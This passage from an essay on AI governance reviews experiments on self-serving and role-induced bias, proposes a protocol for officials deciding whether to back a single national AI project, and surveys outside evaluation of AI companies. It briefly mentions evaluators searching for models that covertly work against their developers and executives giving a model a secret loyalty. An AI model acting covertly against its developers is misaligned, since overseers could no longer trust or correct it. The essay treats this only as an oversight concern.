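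Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded and named the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The motorcyclists' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The award was $30,560, so the two sides' predictions differed by almost half of the amount they were predicting. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. (The "judge" was really an expert who had put a value on the case, but this doesn't affect a comparison between two groups guessing the same number.)

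Pairs with a wider gap took longer to settle and failed more often. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had already found that simulated strikes lasted longer when the negotiators were more biased. If rival AI companies have this bias, they may fail to agree on a slowdown that both would accept if they interpreted the evidence the same way.

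But quarrelsome students might both exaggerate their claims and refuse to settle, without the bias itself preventing agreement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same four researchers addressed this by varying when people learned their roles. Some of the 94 pairs learned their roles before reading the file. The others learned them just before negotiating, after they had read the file and recorded both estimates. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 and 28% failed to settle. Among the others, the predictions differed by about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

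The students who learned their roles late had no side when they made their predictions, so their remaining gap was chance. Once they had roles, they had as much to gain as anyone from a generous view of their own case, and they could have changed their minds. Nearly all of them settled, so most evidently didn't change their minds much. In his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor gives the researchers' reasoning that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. On this account, a stake distorts judgment mostly while a person is taking in the evidence.

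Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, people who knew their roles before reading settled less often, and the extra weight they gave to their own side's arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count their replication as successful, which seems generous. The doubt mainly concerns whether when people learn their roles changes how often they settle; the gap between the two sides' predictions is better established. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found a gap of $21,783 among 26 pairs of MBA students who had received no help in correcting it.

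### Bias that outlasts the motive

In the 1993 experiment, up to $10 depended on the negotiation and only $1 on an accurate guess. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, removed the competing financial motive. They asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine being interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. Each student read the same evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. The researchers then ended the role and offered €5 to anyone who correctly guessed how a real German court had decided the case. Nothing else the students did affected their pay. The former prosecutors still predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than the former defenders, and they put the probability of guilt 16 points higher.

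Stark and Milyavsky note that a later experiment in the series raised the bonus to €100, which had little effect on the bias. The bias also persisted when students had to predict the ruling to prepare for plea bargaining, where an accurate forecast would have helped their own side.

Engel and Glöckner trace the bias to people's tendency to make evidence fit together. Before reading the case, students rated clues like those in it, but set in everyday stories. For example, they judged whether a confident bystander had correctly identified someone bringing flowers to a colleague. When they rated the clues again after the exercise, their ratings had shifted to support their side's version of events, mainly because they played down the evidence against it. New evidence may not correct such a view, since people reinterpret it to match the story they already have.

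Spamann (2024) prefers the name "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the distortion persists after the motive is gone. An AI company employee who owns no shares could come to share the company's view of its own power just by arguing for it at work, and a founder who gave his shares away might keep that view. A safety official who moved from a company to a government would not immediately become impartial. The bias may fade after people leave a role, since other experiments have found that shifts of this kind disappear after some time, but people who stay in the job don't get that time away from it.

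People also differ in how prone they are to self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the motorcycle case to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. The bias was stronger in students with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for clear answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Earlier research found that time pressure and mental fatigue increase this need and that accountability to others reduces it. The time pressure of a race between AI companies could therefore make their leaders more biased even if nobody's stake changed.

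### Auditors, lawyers and drug companies

Students may take an exercise lightly, and they lack training that might protect a professional from bias. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. The auditors read five hypothetical cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Neither age nor years of experience made any difference.

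Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but it appeared even though these auditors had no client to please and no fee to lose. They were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Auditors with a real client might be more biased, or more careful, since approving bad accounts can lead to a lawsuit. A field experiment in India, in which researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, suggests that the effect can be large outside the laboratory.

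Moore and colleagues also tested whether such judgments are sincere. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent advising each of them. The agents first gave a public valuation, then a private one that only the experimenters saw. They earned a $3 bonus if the private valuation came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of professors, which gave them a reason to drop any deliberate exaggeration. The private valuations still leaned the same way as the public ones, and the researchers conclude that the agents believed them. Comparing AI executives' public and private estimates would help in the same way, but few outsiders see the private ones.

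Lawyers misjudge real cases too. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement offer that was better than the result they got in court. These mistakes cost defendants $1.14 million on average and plaintiffs $43,100. More experienced lawyers made them just as often. However, when the lawyers on both sides judge a case accurately, they usually settle it, so cases that go to trial are a skewed sample and don't show how common the bias is.

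In medicine, companies with a stake in the results often pay for the research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results. The usual checks of a study's quality did not explain the difference.

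Sponsors were not assigned at random in these studies, so part of the difference may come from what companies decide to test, which rival treatment they choose for comparison and which results they publish. These choices can affect the results even if no researcher misreads the data. AI developers have similar choices because they design many of the tests of their own models. A company could report every test honestly and still give too favourable a picture of itself if it seldom tested what its own executives could do with a model.

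### Why people miss the bias in themselves

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), they described several biases, including self-serving ones, to Stanford students, who thought they were less biased than the average American. In another study, students compared their own qualities with those of their fellow students, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way and asked whether the ratings had been accurate. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

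Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts. They find no wish to be unfair and conclude that they are being fair. But if a stake works by making some evidence seem stronger, there may be no such wish to find. People can't see others' thoughts, so they judge others' bias by their interests and behaviour.

Knowing about self-serving bias does not remove it. When Babcock and her colleagues warned people in the motorcycle case about the bias, the gap between the sides did not shrink. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot about their own biases.

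These findings support Yudkowsky's warning against relying on a leader's own view of his motives. Amodei calls it awkward to list AI companies among the dangers, which shows that he has noticed a conflict of interest, but not that he has corrected for it. Sacks, the Pentagon's lawyers and the companies' other critics are no better placed to judge their own motives.

The blind spot is one explanation of how two rivals could each honestly see the other as the greater danger. But Pronin and her colleagues measured how biased people think they are, not how dangerous they think they are. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues tested something closer to that question, and reported in 2015 that people who could take more money from a partner were more inclined to believe the partner was corrupt, which gave them an excuse for taking it. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment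 with a larger sample and did not find this. If anything, people's beliefs erred in the opposite direction.

### What power adds to a stake

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave some participants real power over other people's money. Leaders decided alone how much they and their followers would receive, and could raise their own share by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. In a first study of 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In a second study of 240 people, leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, though other researchers should replicate this result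 before anyone relies on it.

These results fit part of Yudkowsky's story of the revolutionary who begins well and then abuses his power. But they concern what leaders did, and a leader who takes more money knows he is taking it. We need evidence of what powerful people believe to tell whether they are honestly mistaken.

David Kipnis tested whether power distorts judgment in *Does power corrupt?* (1972), in which 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated company. Although the workers' output was the same for every supervisor, supervisors who could reward and punish the workers thought less of their performance than supervisors who could only use persuasion, and were more likely to credit the workers' efforts to their own control. In 1998 John Georgesen and Monica Harris pooled the research on power and performance ratings, and found that people with more power tend to rate others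 lower and themselves higher. If this extends to AI companies, their leaders might think better of their own judgment, and worse of everyone else's, as the companies gain power.

Power also seems to make people overconfident. In *Power and overconfident decision-making* (2012), Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported five experiments in which people who felt powerful overestimated the accuracy of their own knowledge and lost money betting on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent at the task. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), Kelly See and colleagues found that professionals who reported having more power took less advice, according to their co-workers. In the paper's last experiment, people in the high-power condition were also less accurate.

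Some of this research uses a method with a poor record. In a typical power-priming study, researchers ask people to write about a time when they had power over someone, then give them an apparently unrelated task. Three of Fast's five experiments used this technique. An influential 2006 study found that such writing made people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. When Many Labs 3, a large collaboration, tested this in 2016 with about 3,000 people, it found essentially no effect. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that "power posing", or standing in an expansive posture, changed their hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect, although participants said they felt more powerful.

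Experiments that give people actual control over others are better evidence, but many of them are small. Surveys of people who hold power at work avoid the artificial setting, but confident people may be more likely to be promoted in the first place. The evidence that power distorts beliefs is therefore weaker than the evidence that taking a side distorts them. An AI company's chief executive has taken a side and also holds power as its leader.

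### From the laboratory to AI strategy

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and none of them was deciding who should control advanced AI. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) review the biases that might affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers, and propose studies to test whether they appear as expected. Until someone runs such studies, the case for bias among AI leaders depends on how closely their situation resembles the experiments.

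The bias is likely to be worse in some ways among AI leaders. The motorcycle case produced a bias because the evidence allowed more than one reading, and evidence about a future seizure of power allows many more. The students argued for less than an hour for a side that a computer or a researcher had assigned to them, whereas AI leaders chose their side and have defended it for years, often to investors or voters. AI leaders also get almost no feedback. Trial lawyers at least learn the verdict, although the Californian study suggests that this doesn't teach them much. A chief executive who thinks his company could be trusted with overwhelming power won't find out whether he is right unless it gets that power, and by then it may be too late to correct him.

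The larger stakes could make judgment more or less accurate. An executive who misjudges the risk of misalignment could die along with everyone else, so he has a better reason to be accurate than a student offered €100. But the bonus failed because wanting to be accurate doesn't tell people in which direction they are wrong. The incentive to be accurate is also weaker for power-concentration risk, since the person who ends up with too much power may benefit greatly from it.

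Companies and governments make these judgments in groups, and a group can cancel out its members' errors only if those errors differ. Suppose *n* executives each estimate the chance that their company will abuse its power. Each estimate contains a shared bias *b* and an independent personal error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

The typical error is the square root of this expression. If the bias is three percentage points and σ is six, the typical error is about 6.7 points for one executive and about 3.5 for the average of ten. Averaging more executives' estimates can't bring it below three. Discussion can even increase a shared error. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who already liked de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him in a group. A committee does better if its members have opposing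 interests, as the American armed services had when they estimated the number of Soviet missiles.

Whether the bias changes a decision also depends on its size. If the two sides in the 1993 experiment erred equally, each was wrong by about 24% of the award. The controllers in the earlier example had to choose between one AI project and several. If they distorted two of the probabilities by the same proportion, they would put the chance that they would abuse their power at 7.6% instead of 10%, and the chance of catastrophe with several projects at 13.6% instead of 11%. The single project would then seem safer, with a total risk of 13.6% against 15.6%, although a disinterested judge would choose several. With a bias half as large, the controllers would still prefer several projects, by 14.3% to 14.8%. The experiments give good reason to suspect that AI leaders judge in their own favour, but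 nobody knows whether errors about dollars carry over to probabilities of disaster, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether the bias is large enough to make those leaders choose wrongly.

The 1995 experiment indicated that a stake distorts judgment more when people have it before they form their view. If the same is true of AI leaders, their views of their own power should be more distorted than their general fear of AI. Amodei, for example, feared misalignment before Anthropic existed, but he could not judge how much power the company should have until it existed, and by then he was running it. Researchers could test this on government officials by asking them to assess a plan for a single AI project. Half of the officials would learn before reading the plan that their own agency would run the project, and the other half would learn this only after giving their answers.

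## What decision makers can do about their own bias

Officials assessing a plan for a single AI project usually know from the start whether their own agency would run it. They therefore need remedies for bias that work on people who already have a stake, and psychologists have tested several.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle case again for their test, with 49 pairs of MBA students. After reading the file, the students in 23 of the pairs also read a note explaining that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so plaintiffs tend to win less than they expect and defendants tend to pay more. These students then listed the weaknesses in their own case.

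| | No exercise | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The exercise closed almost four-fifths of the gap. Because the sample was small, the true remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about $17,000, so the exercise may not have removed all the bias. The students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, although their bargaining results counted towards their grades.

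When the team had only told people about the bias, neither the gap nor the settlement rate changed. But in this experiment the team also used the note to tell each side in which direction it was probably wrong, so the results do not separate the effect of that information from the effect of writing the list. An AI company that copies the exercise should therefore tell its executives that they probably underrate the danger of their own power, then ask them to list the ways they might abuse it. Babcock and her colleagues doubt that experience could replace the exercise, since a litigant who keeps losing can blame unfair judges.

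Reminding people to be neutral seems to do little to reduce their bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students take part in mock Supreme Court hearings of an insider-trading case and then predict who would win. Half of those who argued for the government expected it to win, compared with a fifth of those who argued against it. In two of the six classes, a random half of the students saw a reminder to answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among others who also received their roles in class. Only 51 advocates saw the reminder, so Spamann could have missed a useful effect. He also describes an experiment by Mark Schweizer (2018) that eliminated the bias by having participants estimate each input to a probability calculation separately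 and then showing them the result.

Three other exercises reduced the bias in one study but did not eliminate it. *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023) tested 166 people in the role of legal advisers, and the claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than the defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried warning people about the bias, asking them to take the other side's perspective, and asking them for a second estimate that assumed their first was wrong.

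Reducing a bias only partly can be enough to change a decision when the options are close. In the earlier comparison of one project with several, two small errors together led the controllers to choose a single project. If an exercise removed just over a quarter of each error, they would choose several, as the disinterested judge would.

### Imagining the opposite

Listing weaknesses is one way to do what psychologists call considering the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the method on students with strong views about the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. People usually think the study they agree with is better. The researchers told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated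 a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This question reduced the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. Considering the opposite also helped in a second experiment, on first impressions of people's personalities.

The name-swap test is nearly the same, but it changes who holds the power instead of what a study found. An experiment on climate policy offers some support for it. In *Behind the veil of ignorance* (2011), David Kriss and colleagues asked students in the United States and China how the two countries should share the cost of limiting climate change. Each group favoured its own country. When the researchers hid the countries' identities, the two groups' answers moved closer together.

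People with a stake in a decision rarely consider the opposite unless someone prompts them. Moore and colleagues explain that arguments for one's own side come to mind more easily and can still sway people who later try to be dispassionate. Training may help. In one field experiment, 290 graduate students received a single training session against confirmation bias, either before or after solving a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial hypothesis. But the students had no stake in the launch, so the training might do less for an executive whose own company is involved.

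### Choosing before knowing who benefits

The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested an exercise based on this idea. Before judging a dilemma, participants said what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people it affected. Across seven experiments with over 6,000 people, those who did the exercise were more likely to make choices that served the greater good, including in a real decision about which charity should receive a donation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to impartial thinking, because taking other people's perspectives or reasoning about probabilities did not explain it.

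Favouring the greater good doesn't always require overcoming self-interest, but a later experiment came closer to testing self-serving bias. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers asked Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Among participants aged 60 or over, 62% of those who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient approved, compared with 33% of those who had not. The 62% was similar to the approval rate among younger participants. These percentages are imprecise because the main analysis included only 110 people aged 60 or over.

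*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) tested whether people stand by choices made behind a veil of ignorance, before they know their own position. In a game about harvesting trees, participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-placed players or maximise the total harvest. Some chose before learning their position and others afterwards. The researchers then gave everyone a new position and asked them to choose again.

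In the second of their five studies, some people who had first chosen to help the worst-placed players later stood to gain from the other rule. Among those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil did not have this effect on people who had first chosen to maximise the harvest. In another study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels A and B, and the veil no longer had a detectable effect on the first choice. The veil may therefore work only when people can easily see which option is fairer.

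These exercises are better suited to questions of value than to questions of fact. An official who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in the country will realise that he would almost certainly not be running the AI project. He may then take a seizure of power more seriously, but he will have learned nothing about how likely one is. Real ignorance may do more to improve such estimates, as it seemed to in the motorcycle case when students learned their roles late. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* therefore suggests deliberate ignorance, in which people choose not to learn something that could bias them.

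### Audiences and dissenters

Having to justify a decision to others can also make people more careful, but only under particular conditions, as Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to well-informed listeners whose views they do not know. It also helps if the listeners have a legitimate reason to ask and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular outcome. People who know what the listeners want to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for better ways to defend their decision.

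Advisers on AI strategy usually know what their leaders want. A civil servant may know that the president wants a national AI project, or an employee may know that the chief executive wants to win the AI race. Leaders can get franker advice by not sharing their own views until they have heard it. John F. Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings during the Cuban missile crisis so that they would speak more freely.

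Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the role player believed what he was arguing. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. But Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone.

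Genuine dissent is harder to arrange. When Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that he could become a dictator, he threatened within minutes to stop funding OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Coxon left their companies before issuing their best-known warnings. A company that wants honest objections to its power has to keep employees who object and ask for their views before its leaders commit themselves.

### How disclosure can backfire

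An executive who admits a conflict of interest may leave his listeners worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who wanted a high guess suggested even higher values when the guessers knew about this incentive. Those guessers discounted the advice too little and did worse than guessers who didn't know about the conflict.

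Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who has disclosed his stake may feel that his listeners have been warned and can look after themselves. He may also exaggerate to offset the discount he expects them to apply. Suppose an adviser privately puts a risk at 10%. He says 14% if nobody knows about his stake and 18% if he has disclosed it. If his listeners subtract two points because of the disclosure, they arrive at 16%, which is further from his real view than the 14% they would have believed without it.

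Disclosure works better if the adviser can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. An AI company's founder can't easily avoid the conflict, but a government can choose advisers who own no shares in AI companies and who agree not to work later for the project they advise on.

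Amodei and Phuong both disclose their conflicts of interest. The coin experiment suggests that their audiences may not discount what they say enough, but it gives no reason to think that either of them exaggerates because of the disclosure.

### A protocol for one decision

Suppose a government asks 40 officials and outside advisers whether to back a single national AI project. They could combine several of these remedies in four steps.

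Decision makers would start by estimating the risks before they are told who would run the project. The plan they read describes the project's powers and safeguards but omits the agency, companies and leaders in charge. Each person privately writes down the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of a seizure of power, both for one project and for several, and then sees the totals. Anyone who can guess that they would run the project, such as the head of the agency most likely to be chosen, skips this step. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend generating more options than first come to mind and showing them to each decision maker in a different order. One additional option might be several projects under shared security rules.

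The next step is a name-swap test. A randomly chosen half of the group reads the argument for the project with the intended leaders named, and the other half reads the same argument with a rival named instead. No one reads both versions, because anyone who did could easily make their answers match. If people find the argument weaker with a rival in charge, the group has to justify the difference with reasons that an outsider would recognise. With 20 people reading each version, the group should ignore small differences, which could be due to chance.

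The government then announces who would run the project, and those people each write a case against their own control. They describe specific ways they or their successors could abuse it, such as using the model without monitoring or giving it a secret loyalty. In the experiment with MBA students, nobody showed the lists to the other side, so the students could answer honestly without penalty. Officials could keep their first drafts private for the same reason, but someone else would need to see a later version to check the work.

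Finally, everyone estimates the risks again, and the group records what would change its decision. Suppose its typical estimates have shifted as in the earlier example, with the chance of abuse down from 10% to 8% and the chance of a catastrophe with several projects up from 11% to 13%. The group now prefers one project, because it puts the total risk at 14%, compared with 15% for several. It has to justify each change by explaining what it learned between the two estimates.

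The group should also write down how small a change in its estimates would reverse the choice. On these figures, it should drop the single project if its estimate of the chance of abuse rises above 9%, or if its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with several projects falls below 12%. It can name events that would move its estimates that far, such as a leader refusing an audit.

This last step has a distant parallel in medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American heart trials from before and after researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure. The share reporting a clear benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but researchers who have named their outcome can no longer pick a more flattering one afterwards.

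| Step | Evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before knowing who benefits | The motorcycle case, though a replication found a much smaller effect on settlement; DeepMind's game | That officials would not guess who benefits, and that their early estimates would last |
| Name-swap test | The death-penalty and climate experiments | That it works on arguments about who should control AI |
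| Case against one's own control | The MBA students' lists | That it works on people who chose their side and have defended it for years |
| Record of what would change the decision | Only the parallel with clinical trials | That a government would act on the record |

Nobody has tested the four steps together.

### Going through the motions

A group that wants the project could complete every step and still approve it. Its members could list trivial weaknesses, find a reason why the rival is different, and promise to stop only in circumstances they never expect to arise. They might become more confident, as people can after hearing a devil's advocate, or feel free to make stronger claims, like the advisers who had disclosed their conflict of interest.

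The MBA students could also have done their exercise badly, since nobody would reward them for a good list or use it against them, yet their predictions changed. This suggests that an exercise can reduce sincere bias even if nobody enforces it. But the students also had a reason to be accurate, because they paid legal fees until they agreed. Someone who hopes to control a national AI project may lose much less by misjudging his own trustworthiness. And if he already knows the danger and wants the power anyway, his error isn't one of judgment, so listing his weaknesses won't correct it.

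The protocol is harder to fake if the group cannot revise its early answers. Anyone who compares the early and later estimates can then see whether they moved in the members' favour once the members learned who would be in charge, even if the members themselves did not notice. Someone outside the group has to hold the early estimates and be free to publish the comparison. The group gives others a reason to trust it more when it changes an estimate, adds a safeguard or drops the project because of what it found, not when it merely completes the steps.

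## Whether outside reviewers can correct the judgment

Someone outside the group can keep its early estimates and publish how they changed, but this works only if the group can't choose a friendly outsider or block publication. Strictly, outside review means examination by people whom the decision maker does not appoint, pay or direct. How close an arrangement comes to this depends on who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, and who decides what they examine and what they may publish.

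A company that controls any one part of an outside review can weaken it without asking anyone to lie. If it appoints the reviewers, it can choose people who share its assumptions, and if it pays them, they have a reason to please it. If it sets the scope, they may spend all their time on questions it doesn't mind answering. If it controls publication, it can withhold what they found.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

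The best evidence on reviewers' appointment and pay comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A private firm visited the plant three times for each audit to measure emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

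Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the regulator could strike them off for filing false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

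Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring more honest auditors.

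Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the average effect, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

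The researchers made all the changes at once, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed, though reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. They also argue that some of the changes would not work alone. For example, paying auditors from a central fund does little good if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

It is less clear that the same rules would correct an honest error. An auditor who reports a reading he never took knows it is false, but a reviewer who shares an AI company's assumptions may sincerely overlook a problem. Bonuses for accuracy did little to reduce bias among the German students who had argued one side of a court case. Reviewers' judgments are also harder to check, because nobody can measure the chance that a chief executive will abuse his power the way a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions. An overseer could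 instead test the reviewers by planting a known problem, such as a record of an executive using an unmonitored model, and checking whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind by the economist David Rahman.

The experiment also depended on a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before it began, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An accurate report on an AI company will have less effect if nobody can act on it.

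### What AI companies have agreed to

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic began by giving access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.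 Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval to publish them. The consultancy Accenture is also an evaluator, and Anthropic pays for its work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they evaluate. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, but its staff in the joint group would not welcome a damning report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no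 other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI has offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people and four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed something broader. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says that the access is nothing like an employee's and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

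The rules on evidence from employees matter most for judging leaders, because employees' accounts may be the only evidence of what executives told them to do. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also give the company some control over what the public learns about its executives.

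Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, includes OpenAI's response that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

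The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September, leaves even more to the companies. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord encourages each company to hire an external auditor, who would report to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that this committee is the company's own board. He holds most of the votes that elect Meta's board. No public authority receives the auditor's reports or can impose a penalty.

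State law could make review harder to avoid. In 2025, California legislators proposed two bills on outside reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose among several such bodies, they could look for a lenient one, as the Gujarat plants did. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but companies would still have chosen their own auditors. Anthropic has backed SB 315 in Illinois, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* groups with the transparency bills of California and New York.

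Under the EU's AI Act, the company does not choose its reviewer. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can fine the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models at public expense, but developers give it access voluntarily.

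| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
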